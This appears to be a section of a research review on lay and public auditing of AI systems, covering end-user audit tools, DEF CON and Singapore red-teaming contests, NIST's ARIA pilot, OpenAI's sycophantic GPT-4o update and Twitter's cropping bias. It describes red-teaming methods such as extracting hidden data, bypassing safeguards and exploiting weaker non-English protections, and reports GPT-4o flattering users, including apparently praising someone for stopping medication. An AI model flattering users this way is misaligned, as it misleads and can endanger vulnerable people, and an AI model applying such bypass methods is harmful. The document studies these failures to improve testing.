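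Seven participants treated the search results as evidence about the world. One saw many women and few men in a set of pictures and concluded that the occupation must be mostly female. This is a serious weakness in a tester, because the system's output has changed the standard the person uses to judge it.

Group discussion helped with some of these problems. In one workshop, a participant wondered whether a set of earring pictures that showed only white women came from a company's advertisement rather than a Google search. Another group asked whether the person who filed a report had personalised advertising switched on. But the groups often could not settle such questions because the original report lacked the necessary information.

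Image search is also easy to audit because it displays dozens of results at once, so a pattern is visible immediately, whereas a chatbot gives one answer at a time. The study's only benchmark was the researchers' own list of expected biases, and no experts did the same searches for comparison.

### IndieLabel: from twenty comments to thousands

An individual usually sees too few of a system's decisions to detect a pattern. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a web tool called IndieLabel to address this problem. They tried it on Perspective API, a widely used filter that scores how toxic an online comment is. Publishers such as the New York Times use the filter to pick out comments for a moderator or to reject them automatically.

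Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the border between toxic and acceptable.
2. A model learns from these ratings and predicts how the same user would rate a much larger set of comments. This takes about 30 seconds.
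3. The user chooses a topic, or creates one from a list of words, and sees a chart of where the filter agrees and disagrees with their predicted ratings.
4. The user reads the comments behind the chart, picks out examples, and writes a report for the developer explaining what the filter gets wrong.

The second step uses collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films. The model's training data include individual ratings from many people on the same comments. If a user's 20 ratings resemble those of certain earlier raters, the model uses those raters' ratings of other comments to predict how the user would rate them. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour. Without such a tool, the user would have to rate thousands of comments by hand.

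Seventeen people without technical training tried it. Working separately, they found the same sorts of problems that experts had reported in the filter. They also raised problems that earlier audits had underreported. The filter let through veiled hate that reinforces a stigma, and it wrongly flagged slurs that the groups concerned have reclaimed. According to Stanford HAI, some participants also found that it flagged too many comments that merely discussed race or sexual assault.

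Participants sometimes disagreed about what counted as a fault. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when a writer used it to insult someone, while others did not want to see it at all. A more accurate filter could not satisfy both groups, so someone would have to choose which preference to follow.

This is some of the best evidence that lay auditors can add to what experts find, because experts had already examined the same filter. But the study compares its participants with past audits, not with experts who also had half an hour with the same tool. Experts using IndieLabel might have found the reclaimed slurs too.

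The tool's predictions can also be wrong. Users can catch a wrongly predicted disagreement with the filter by reading the comments, but they have little reason to check when the tool wrongly predicts that they agree, so the real disagreement stays hidden. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance later worked with the Stanford researchers to release a public prototype, which Lam, Pan and colleagues announced in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. Anyone auditing a different system without its developer's help would first have to obtain suitable data.

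### Auditing an image generator together

*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for auditing systems that generate images from written prompts. Users can compare the results of two prompts side by side, review their earlier prompts, read examples from past expert audits, and see which topics other users have covered. On a report form, they describe what they observed, why it might be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Other users can then discuss the report or check whether it makes sense.

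The researchers gave the tool to 45 students at an American university, who spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. The students could then continue the discussion online for three weeks. They produced 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people", which were noticeably better in quality.

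The expert examples helped students get started but also influenced what they looked for. Students who read more examples filed more reports for each prompt they tried, and many of those reports were close variations on the examples. The reports also covered a narrow range of topics. Race and gender made up 69% of students' tags for the affected group, and stereotyping made up 56% of their tags for the type of harm. No report combined age with sexual orientation, or disability with education. More testers of this kind would probably file more reports on the same few topics, even though the tool showed users which topics others had neglected.

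To check the reports, Deng and colleagues recruited 84 people through an online platform. On average, 80% of them said they could understand why the student found the result harmful. In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood the harm but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspected that these reports came from students whose social group was underrepresented among the checkers. If so, a majority vote could discard the reports for which a developer most needs outside help.

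Ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry read the reports and found them useful, though they only imagined how they might use them. The paper concludes that the students uncovered previously undetected biases. Many students did notice things they had missed at first, but no experts or automated tool examined the same generator for comparison, so the study cannot show how much of what the students found was new to the field.

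### Judging government systems from a description

An audit can also ask people which uses of AI are dangerous. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to assess 13 scenarios in which a government uses an algorithm to help make decisions. Participants first followed a worked example in which a fictional social worker showed how to use knowledge of a community to evaluate a hiring system.

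Participants' risk ratings were in line with the severity that experts had assigned to the scenarios, and participants adjusted their judgements to the context while keeping the same basic values. This agreement with experts is encouraging, but it concerns how people judge the stakes of a decision, not whether they can find faults in a system. Someone can recognise that a mistake about child protection would be worse than one about parking without being able to tell whether a particular system makes such mistakes.

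The researchers also found that participants who recognised a bias did not necessarily prioritise it when considering how to improve the system. A panel of residents evaluating a system could therefore correctly identify an unfairness and still vote to spend the money on something else.

### Letting a community write the standard

In most of these studies, people examined a system's output and said what was wrong with it. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) involved people earlier, in deciding what a good result would be. If a community helps write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging output, a developer can use it to test many models without calling everyone back each time.

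The researchers held hour-long online workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the United Kingdom, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Each group considered two objects from its own culture. The British group, for example, discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing by touch. Participants looked at real and AI-generated pictures, or heard descriptions of them, and said whether each picture could represent the object to the public. They then listed what mattered most in a good depiction.

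The researchers turned these comments into yes-or-no criteria, and a picture had to meet every criterion to pass. For instance, a picture of a guide cane failed if the cane had a crooked handle, because that made it look like a walking stick, which mostly sighted people use. The researchers left out points on which participants disagreed, such as whether a cane could have red tape on it. This made the criteria easier to apply, but the researchers acknowledged that it risks favouring the dominant view within a community.

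#### The comparison with an automated rubric

Johnson and colleagues also used GPT-4o to write a rubric for each object. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, was close to the community's. Its rubric for the braille notetaker required a display "for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circle on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone. A newer model might avoid these mistakes, but even complete knowledge of notetakers would not give it the authority to make some choices for blind people. Blind participants preferred pictures of notetakers with a braille keyboard, although many real ones have an ordinary keyboard, because they wanted to promote reading and writing by touch.

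The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o could apply the community's rubrics to 300 new pictures from five image generators. Its judgements matched those of a member of the research team in 78% to 88% of cases, depending on the object. High agreement was easy to reach because the human judge had rejected most of the pictures. Only 8% of the notetaker pictures passed, so a program that rejected every picture would have matched the human judge 92% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. Rejecting everything would have done at least as well as GPT-4o for five of the six objects, all except the guide cane. GPT-4o recognised colours well but had trouble with shapes and arrangements, including whether the braille dots were valid.

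In this study, a language model could not reliably write the standard in place of the community or apply it in place of a person. The rubrics matched the majority of participants on more than 80% of the workshop pictures, but the researchers had written them using the participants' judgements of those same pictures, and participants disagreed with each other on a third of them.

#### When students disagree with the labels

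Affected people can also challenge a standard that experts have written. In Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues' *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), four pupils aged about 13 or 14 checked the labels, such as "off-task" or "claim", that GPT-5.1 had given each sentence of their conversations in a mathematics class. Researchers intend such labels to show how well pupils take part and work together.

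The researchers tested the system on 41,196 short pieces of classroom speech that six current and former educators had labelled. They used the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the right sentences the system finds with the share of its labels that are correct. The system scored 0.95 for recognising questions and 0.82 for off-task talk, but only 0.47 for disagreement.

The pupils accepted most of the labels. One, whom the paper calls Ximena, objected when the system marked "Math pisses me off" as off-task. She had said it while trying to solve a problem and considered it part of doing the work. A boy called Diego had said he felt the answer was 28, and the system labelled his statement as a claim. He explained he had only been guessing, and asked why there was no category for a guess.

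Diego's question revealed a problem that more accurate labelling could not fix, because the educators' scheme had no suitable category. Ximena's objection is harder to assess. She knew what she had meant, but she was reviewing the conversation weeks later, and few pupils like being labelled off-task. A teacher might reasonably want to separate frustration from calculation and still agree that "off-task" is an unfair name for frustration.

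The study does not directly compare pupils with adults either. The educators had labelled conversations from the previous school year, so the results don't show how often pupils and educators would have disagreed about the same sentence. With only four pupils from one classroom, the study can show that a standard has gaps but not how common those gaps are.

### What a direct comparison would need

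The comparisons in these studies suggest that lay testers find some faults that experts do not, but cannot show which group finds more. None of the studies ran the test needed to measure that, in which researchers would give lay testers, experts and an automated tool the same system and the same number of hours. Judges who did not know the source of each report would then decide which reports described real faults and how serious those faults were.

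The overlap between the groups' findings would be as informative as their totals. Suppose experts find 40 real faults and lay testers find 30, with 20 of them shared, so that together they find 50. If the groups search independently and every fault is equally easy to find, the results suggest that the experts found two-thirds of all the faults, since they found 20 of the lay testers' 30. The total would then be about 60, with about 10 still unfound. In practice, both groups will notice the obvious faults, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate of what remains too low.

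Such a comparison should also count false alarms. A group that files 300 reports to find 30 faults may make more work for a developer than one that finds 25 faults in 40 reports. The people who check the reports need some knowledge of the affected groups, or they may mistake a real harm for a false alarm, as probably happened in WeAudit.

### What it costs the testers

DeVos and colleagues paid participants $20 for the interview, $25 for the workshop, and $5 for each diary report, up to $30 for six reports. Participants submitted just over seven reports on average, which means many of them did some of the work unpaid. People who posted about Twitter's cropping tool or the Apple Card did similar work for large companies as volunteers.

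Paying people per report also means they aren't paid for time spent on searches that don't produce one. WeAudit users tried an average of five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. Some users who submitted few reports relative to the number of prompts they tried wrote reports that the industry evaluators found especially valuable. One evaluator said it would be unfair to pay only for finished reports, but worried that if companies paid for time, some people would just pretend to explore.

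Pay also differs greatly between countries. Johnson and colleagues paid participants £75 in the United Kingdom and 500 rupees, then worth about £5, in India. Living costs explain some of the difference, but a company that tests its product worldwide would have an obvious reason to recruit where pay is low.

#### Distress

People who audit a toxicity filter have to read abuse, and people who look for stereotypes often find insulting pictures of their own group. Johnson and colleagues cited research suggesting that repeated exposure to such pictures can leave people feeling disempowered. They therefore generated all the pictures before the workshops so that they could choose what participants saw and avoid repeating the same kind of error.

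This protection gives participants less control over the audit. Those who see only pictures that researchers have selected cannot follow up their own suspicions the way the WeAudit students could. Deng and colleagues suggested that governments look to the rules proposed for content moderators, who remove abusive posts for a living, when deciding how companies should protect testers.

#### Asking the same people again

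Every developer has good reason to recruit testers from the groups its system is most likely to fail, but some of these groups are small. If 50 companies each want 20 braille users for a workshop, they have 1,000 places to fill, probably from the same few hundred people on the relevant mailing lists.

Deng and colleagues tested their tool on students, partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early prototype. As a result, the study provides little evidence of how the tool would work for those communities. Some students wrote few reports but enjoyed commenting on other people's, so the researchers suggested dividing audits into smaller tasks and letting participants choose how much to take on.

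Participants may also get nothing in return. Johnson and colleagues warned that a one-off workshop can become exploitative if researchers misuse the results or pay too little, and that the products may not improve. They advised telling participants beforehand how the results would be used and what benefits to expect. To reduce the work, they suggested showing a community a machine-written rubric first and holding full workshops only where it was badly wrong. This check would have caught the notetaker with a visual display, but it might have missed the preference for braille keyboards, because a rubric that allowed either kind of keyboard would have contained no factual error to correct.

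## Public testing events and government field tests

University researchers have mostly run lay audits with a few dozen people. Public testing events bring together hundreds or thousands of people, usually for a few hours or days, to look for faults in the same AI systems. Many of these events are contests, and the scoring rules influence what participants look for and report.

### The DEF CON contest of 2023

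In August 2023, 2,244 people tested chatbots at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the developers whose models they tested: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that evaluates algorithms, organised the contest with SeedAI and AI Village, and the White House supported it. Most participants were conference-goers, but SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states.

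The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, describe 21 tasks. Participants tried, for example, to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, invent an American law, or claim that some groups of people are worth less than others. They held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 that they thought had succeeded. Judges accepted 2,702 of these, or 42%. Each success earned points, and the top three players each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

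ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reported that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty mathematics, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false legal information. Participants submitted only the conversations they believed had worked, so these rates do not measure how often the models failed. They partly reflect how well participants could judge their own success, since a wrong sum is easier to recognise than a wrong statement about the law, which may take some research to check. About 15% of all conversations led to an accepted submission, but ordinary users would presumably see fewer failures because they are not trying to cause them.

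Participants also preferred some tasks to others. The credit card task attracted 2,350 conversations, compared with 275 for false information about citizens' rights, such as how to vote or file taxes. Participants probably found it more fun to extract a secret number than to check tax rules. People who rely on a chatbot for tax advice might have spent more of the time on citizens' rights.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' report. The organisers noted that people could get the same false or biased answers by accident in an ordinary chat, which is a good reason to take the results seriously even though hackers produced them. The organisers also found that the models often matched the user's tone but did not generally make aggressive conversations more extreme.

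However, the data did not identify which developer's model had produced each answer, so the public could not use them to press a particular company to improve. The systems were also hard to compare because some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with additional safeguards. Google and Cohere both had models in the contest and employees among the report's authors, who said they had carried out the analysis independently.

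The contest came too late to affect the release of many of these systems, which CyberScoop described as already on the market. Developers could still use the results to improve their next versions.

### Asking for systematic faults

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the following year's contest, which had a narrower aim. The 495 participants tested a single language model, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and had to show that its behaviour did not match its documentation. The organisers had deliberately made the documentation's claims too ambitious for the model to meet.

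One bad answer was usually not enough to show a fault, because language models sometimes fail by chance and a single failure may be consistent with an error rate that the developer has already disclosed. If the documentation says that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, a tester who gets one request through has found nothing new, but showing that the filter misses 30 out of 100 requests about a particular subject would establish a fault. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad answers. The software recorded every prompt and response, so nobody could strengthen a case by leaving out the model's good answers.

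Participants filed 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. A panel from the Allen Institute, the safety organisation UL Research Institutes and other groups judged the reports. McGregor and colleagues compared judging each report to a small peer review. The panel sent most reports back at the first check. The most common reason was that a report gave one example of a known weakness without showing a systematic fault.

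The prizes changed what people submitted. On the first day, the panel introduced a $50 prize for interesting single examples, alongside a $500 prize for systematic faults. Participants then submitted so many single examples of ways past the model's safeguards that the panel stopped paying for them by the evening. One security engineer complained about both the original standard and the later change, but kept working and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues thought he would have given up without the early $50 prizes. Paying only for thorough work may therefore drive away people who could learn to do it, but paying for every example will bring in many similar ones.

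Most participants tried to get past the safeguards, although they could also have reported harmless answers that contradicted the documentation. McGregor and colleagues attributed this to DEF CON's audience, who like to understand how to control systems. Volunteers at a hacking conference are probably good at finding faults an attacker might exploit, but there is less reason to expect them to notice when a chatbot explains a pension badly.

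The reports led the panel to discover that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than the panel expected, which made the safeguards easier to bypass. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this fault.

The panel decided whether reports justified changes to OLMo's documentation. Such changes can stop a developer from overstating what its model can do, but they do not make the model safer.

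### Stereotypes in nine countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wanted testers who would notice faults that American and European developers might miss. In November 2024, it brought 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies from nine Asian countries to Singapore, according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. Participants looked for stereotypes in four language models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, in English and in regional languages.

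Before the contest, the specialists chose the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in their own countries, and India's delegation also named caste as a priority. This made the exercise partly participatory, but the testers were specialists whom partner institutes had helped select, so they could not represent everyone the stereotypes might hurt.

The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that each delegation had five testers and one annotator, who checked submissions. The testers worked for two hours in English and two hours in their own language. IMDA asked them to behave like ordinary users with no bad intentions. It also gave the models codenames so a developer's reputation would not influence the testers.

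Annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 conversations that testers flagged in Singapore, or about 30 per tester. Gender bias accounted for 26.1% of these, followed by bias about race, religion or ethnicity (22.8%) and geography or national identity (22.6%). In the online round, annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104 submissions. Specialists could thus readily find stereotypes without acting as attackers, but these counts don't measure how often ordinary users would meet one, because the testers were looking for them and earned points for each success. The annotators in Singapore also belonged to delegations competing for prizes, which may have made them more lenient, although IMDA trained them and gave them written guidelines.

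Regional languages produced 69.4% of the accepted conversations. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English, but acknowledged that testers' language skills had affected the result. The University of Tokyo reported that the teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India found it easier to get harmful answers in English, while the other teams found it easier in their own languages.

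The scoring system also affected the results. A single message produced a biased answer in 86.1% of the successful cases, but IMDA had designed the scoring to encourage single-message tests because they are easier to turn into a benchmark. If the contest had given more points for long conversations, testers would probably have found more faults that take several messages to appear.

Testers noticed several problems other than stereotypes. Teams from India and Vietnam reported outdated facts about their populations, and the Chinese team found models favouring disadvantaged groups without a factual basis. Thailand's team sometimes got nonsense in unrelated languages. Many delegations found the testing platform faulty. Testers wanted future events to include students and volunteers with more time to examine the conversations.

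IMDA plans to use the results to build automated tests, because human testing takes many people and a lot of time. Developers could then check each new model for the concerns that the delegations raised, but an offline evaluation like this cannot detect a stereotype that nobody has yet reported.

#### The 2026 round

Singapore's next round tested for a different risk, data leakage. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated applications. Success meant obtaining a hidden code, so the result did not depend on anyone's view of what was offensive.

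Applications tended to leak data faster in languages nobody had tuned them for. One participant needed more than an hour to get the data in English but got it immediately in Khmer. The same application could protect its data on one attempt and reveal it on the next. Because the applications were simulations, the results show a weakness developers should look for, but not how common it is in real products.

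### Three tests of the same application

In a contest, people try to make a system fail, so the results are weak evidence of how well it serves someone who just wants help. NIST, the American standards agency, designed its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme (ARIA) to examine both situations. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications.

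Each application attempted at least one of three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing later episodes, planning meals around a person's diet, or helping someone plan a trip. These tasks stood in for more serious risks. For example, the *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) used television spoilers as a substitute for dangerous information that a model should withhold. This is safer for testers, but the results may not apply to the more serious risks, because a developer may have trained a model thoroughly to withhold information about weapons without ever considering spoilers.

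NIST then tested the applications in three ways:

- In **model testing**, it gave each application a short set of fixed prompts.
- In **red teaming**, people tried to make the application break its rules.
- In **field testing**, people pursued an everyday goal, such as planning a meal that suited their own diet, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed.

The field test resembled ordinary use more than a contest does, though testers still had an assigned task. Afterwards they said whether the application had been helpful and accurate, whether they trusted it, and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip. NIST did not check whether they actually did. It recruited the testers itself and set no pass mark, according to Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*.

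#### How NIST built the scores

NIST combined the results in a "measurement tree", a method that *Branching Out* (2025) presents as a way to bring together different kinds of evidence. The tree starts with answers to individual questions and combines them in stages into one score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. The example scores that NIST (2025) published fit the following steps:

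1. Trained annotators answer questions about each conversation, such as whether the application broke a rule. In red teaming and field testing, the testers also complete a questionnaire.
2. For each type of test, the annotators' answers are averaged into one score. The testers' answers produce a second score, which is an average in red teaming and a median in field testing.
3. The average of the annotators' and testers' scores becomes the score for that type of test. Model testing uses only the annotators' score, because no human tester takes part.
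4. The highest of the three test scores becomes the overall score.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application's overall score came from a different type of test. The television guide would have looked much less risky than its overall score suggests if NIST had used only fixed prompts, as would the meal planner if NIST had used only field testing. NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task, but scores for the same application also differed between types of test.

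#### Why the tests disagreed

The meal planner probably did worse on the fixed prompts because they were harder. The eight prompts asked for a Fourth of July barbecue and introduced a vegetarian guest, a nut allergy, coeliac disease, a $50 budget and a preference for raw food. Field testers asked about their own diets, and many of them may have had few restrictions. The better result in the field test therefore does not show that the meal planner was safe for someone with coeliac disease. A field test of that would need to recruit people with the disease.

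The television guide's higher risk score in field testing, 4.29, reflects unhelpful answers rather than more spoilers. Testers' responses gave it a risk score of zero for revealing spoilers, and annotators' score for broken rules fell from 5.00 in model testing to 3.26 in field testing. But testers rated the guide only at the midpoint of the scale for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. Counting unhelpful answers made sense because NIST was measuring whether each application did what its users needed, but someone who saw only the "risk" score could easily misunderstand the problem.

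The tests also used different questions, though annotators answered five of the same ones in model testing and field testing. On those five, the television guide's average rose only from 2.29 to 2.88, while the meal planner's fell from 6.30 to 2.84. The meal planner's fall therefore reflected a real difference between the two sets of conversations, but most of the television guide's rise came from questions that were not used in model testing.

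The guide's result also depends on using the median of the field testers' answers. With the average, its field-testing score would have been about 3.46, slightly below its red-teaming score, and ordinary use would no longer have appeared to reveal the most risk.

#### A very small pilot

The full set of annotations covered 508 conversations, an average of about 73 per application. Testing an application with 73 conversations would have only about a 7% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 1,000, according to the fault-discovery formula. Model testing was smaller still, with three prompts for the television guide, five for the trip planner and eight for the meal planner.

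Deciding what counted as a failure was also difficult. Four annotators made 964 risk assessments, and in 111 they could not tell whether the application had broken a rule. The example scores have no margins of error, which NIST says it is working to add. The pilot tested seven applications, and the published examples include only three of them. This is enough to show that NIST's method is workable and that the type of test can change the result, but not whether field testing generally finds more or less risk than fixed prompts.

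NIST had always meant the pilot to be small. In *AI Evaluations* (2024), NIST expected that later field tests might involve several thousand people. Those larger tests do not seem to have taken place. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, NIST's page of programme documents, lists only material from the pilot.

In 2026 NIST instead worked on advice for others who want to run such tests. In August it asked for comments on *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments that suit their own needs. In September it published an ARIA planning manual, which it describes as an outline of the elements of a holistic evaluation. NIST (2026) also launched a programme in July that uses hidden data to score models volunteered by developers, so it does not involve live users.

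Better instructions could help a hospital or school test a system before buying it. But a procedure run entirely by the developer is still developer self-regulation.

### Results that the public never saw

A government can test AI systems without publishing the results. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days testing AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of ARIA. The researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that NIST never published the finished report.

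The reason the report went unpublished is less certain. Several people familiar with the exercise told WIRED that officials withheld it to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, so the political explanation rests largely on anonymous sources.

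Company representatives attended, so developers could have learned about the faults and fixed them. Customers did not get the same information to help them decide whether to keep using the products. Participants also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to use. Publishing that criticism could have helped other testers without telling anyone how to attack a system.

### Testing for show

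A public contest lets a company appear open to criticism without committing to act on it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) found that red-teaming exercises differed widely in their purpose, which was often vague, and in the decisions they informed. It argued that treating red teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to "security theater", precautions that look reassuring but do little to protect anyone. After the 2024 contest, CSET was still asking what red teaming measures and whether policymakers and developers want the same things from it.

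The 2023 contest is the most open to this criticism. It tested models already in public use, and its results did not identify the models' developers. The 2024 contest at least compared one named model with written promises. ARIA also guarded against publicity stunts by prohibiting participating organisations from advertising that they had taken part or making claims about their performance. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reported that the programme does not certify products.

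The criticism is weaker if an event has another purpose. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) presents public participation as a way to raise awareness of how AI systems can fail and to put communities' concerns first. By that standard, the 2023 contest may have been worthwhile for the 220 students whom SeedAI brought to Las Vegas, even if no developer changed a model in response to their findings.

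## Release failures that developers' own tests missed

Participants in testing events look for faults deliberately, but users also find them by accident after a release. In a few cases, the developer has then publicly explained what its own checks had shown beforehand. OpenAI's explanation of the flattering GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025, is among the most detailed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

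The first signs of trouble were emails that users sent to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders in March 2025, a month before the update. The senders believed that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was then searching conversations for problems such as fraud, but not for signs of psychological distress.

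The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal that used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to score the model's answers in training.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model trained on their clicks can learn to agree too much. OpenAI had said in a shorter explanation a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

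#### What the checks showed

The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those on behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules discouraged it, and Anthropic had had a test for it since 2022. A version that employees called HH stood out among a handful of candidates in the A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. But staff who tried the model by hand felt that something was off.

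The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, staff had identified the fault before launch and the company released the model anyway. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

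The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) described a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to praise someone for coming off their medication. On Sunday, Altman admitted there was a problem, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

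Public ridicule led OpenAI to withdraw the most obviously flattering model within days, but the version it restored, which employees called GG, was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August it released a less flattering default model, GPT-5. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although that count covers the chatbot as a whole rather than one version.

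#### Users exposed the fault and helped cause it

Members of the public needed no training or special access to recognise, in two days, a fault that had not shown up in OpenAI's scores. The fault may have been common enough for a small panel to find. If one conversation in ten had contained absurd praise, a sample of 30 would have had about a 96% chance of including at least one such conversation.

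But users' approval had helped cause the fault, because OpenAI used their clicks in training and then gave the A/B results more weight than the testers' doubts. Employees were the ones who noticed before launch that HH was odd.

Users could be both helpful and misleading because they were judging different things. In an A/B test, people judge answers to their own questions, and they enjoy being flattered. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also rated flattering answers higher. People who saw screenshots were judging praise meant for someone else. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quoted the AI researcher John Schulman as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer.

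Testers would have been more likely to find the fault if they had read each other's conversations and explained what they disliked, instead of only rating answers. OpenAI's promised opt-in test phase could help in the same way if the company asks volunteers for more than ratings.

Lambert was fairly sympathetic to the people who made the decision. He estimated that they had hundreds of measurements to weigh against a few colleagues' unease, and he noted that odd-seeming models are common in AI development. OpenAI has not published how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If this happens often, a rule that let such doubts stop a launch would also stop many good updates.

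### Twitter's photo cropping

Twitter, now called X, tested its image-cropping tool for bias before launch and found none. From 2018, the site cropped photographs around the point where a model predicted people would look first. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the pre-launch test. Staff joined two faces into one image and recorded which face the model picked, with 200 trials for each comparison, such as white against Black or male against female.

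In September 2020, users posted examples in which Twitter's image-cropping tool kept a white person in the picture and cut out a Black one. Twitter replied that its testing had found no evidence of racial or gender bias, but that it had more analysis to do, according to WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* (2020). Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra then ran 10,000 trials for each comparison between groups, as described in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). The model chose white people over Black people 54% of the time and women over men 58% of the time, according to Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). A model with no preference would have chosen each group 50% of the time.

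The original test was probably too small. With 200 trials, chance can easily move the result by 7 percentage points in either direction, so a true rate of 54% would have stood out only about one time in five. With 10,000 trials, the margin shrinks to 1 point. If the photographs in the two tests were similar, Twitter could have found the racial bias before launch by running more trials of its own test.

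Users gave Twitter a reason to re-examine the model, but their evidence could not establish whether it was systematically biased. One user pointed out at the time that a single example does not show a systematic bias. Another ran 92 trials with faces on a plain white background and found that the model tended to prefer Black people. Yee and colleagues thought contrast might explain this, because most of their photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out.

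Their research did not confirm a second complaint, that the tool cropped pictures of women to show their bodies instead of their heads. The tool missed the head in at most three of every 100 photographs of either sex, usually because it focused on something like the number on a sports shirt. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* later examined the same complaint using full-length photographs with logos in the background, so the result may depend on the kind of picture.

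Users also objected that they had no say in how the site cropped their photographs. Yee and colleagues concluded that equal rates for each group would not answer this objection, and recommended replacing the tool with something that gave people more control. In March 2021, Twitter began testing showing ordinary photographs in full in its phone apps. It had released the change to everyone by 19 May, about eight months after the complaints. A panel of users could plausibly have raised this objection before the 2018 launch, but would have been much less likely to detect a 54% preference.

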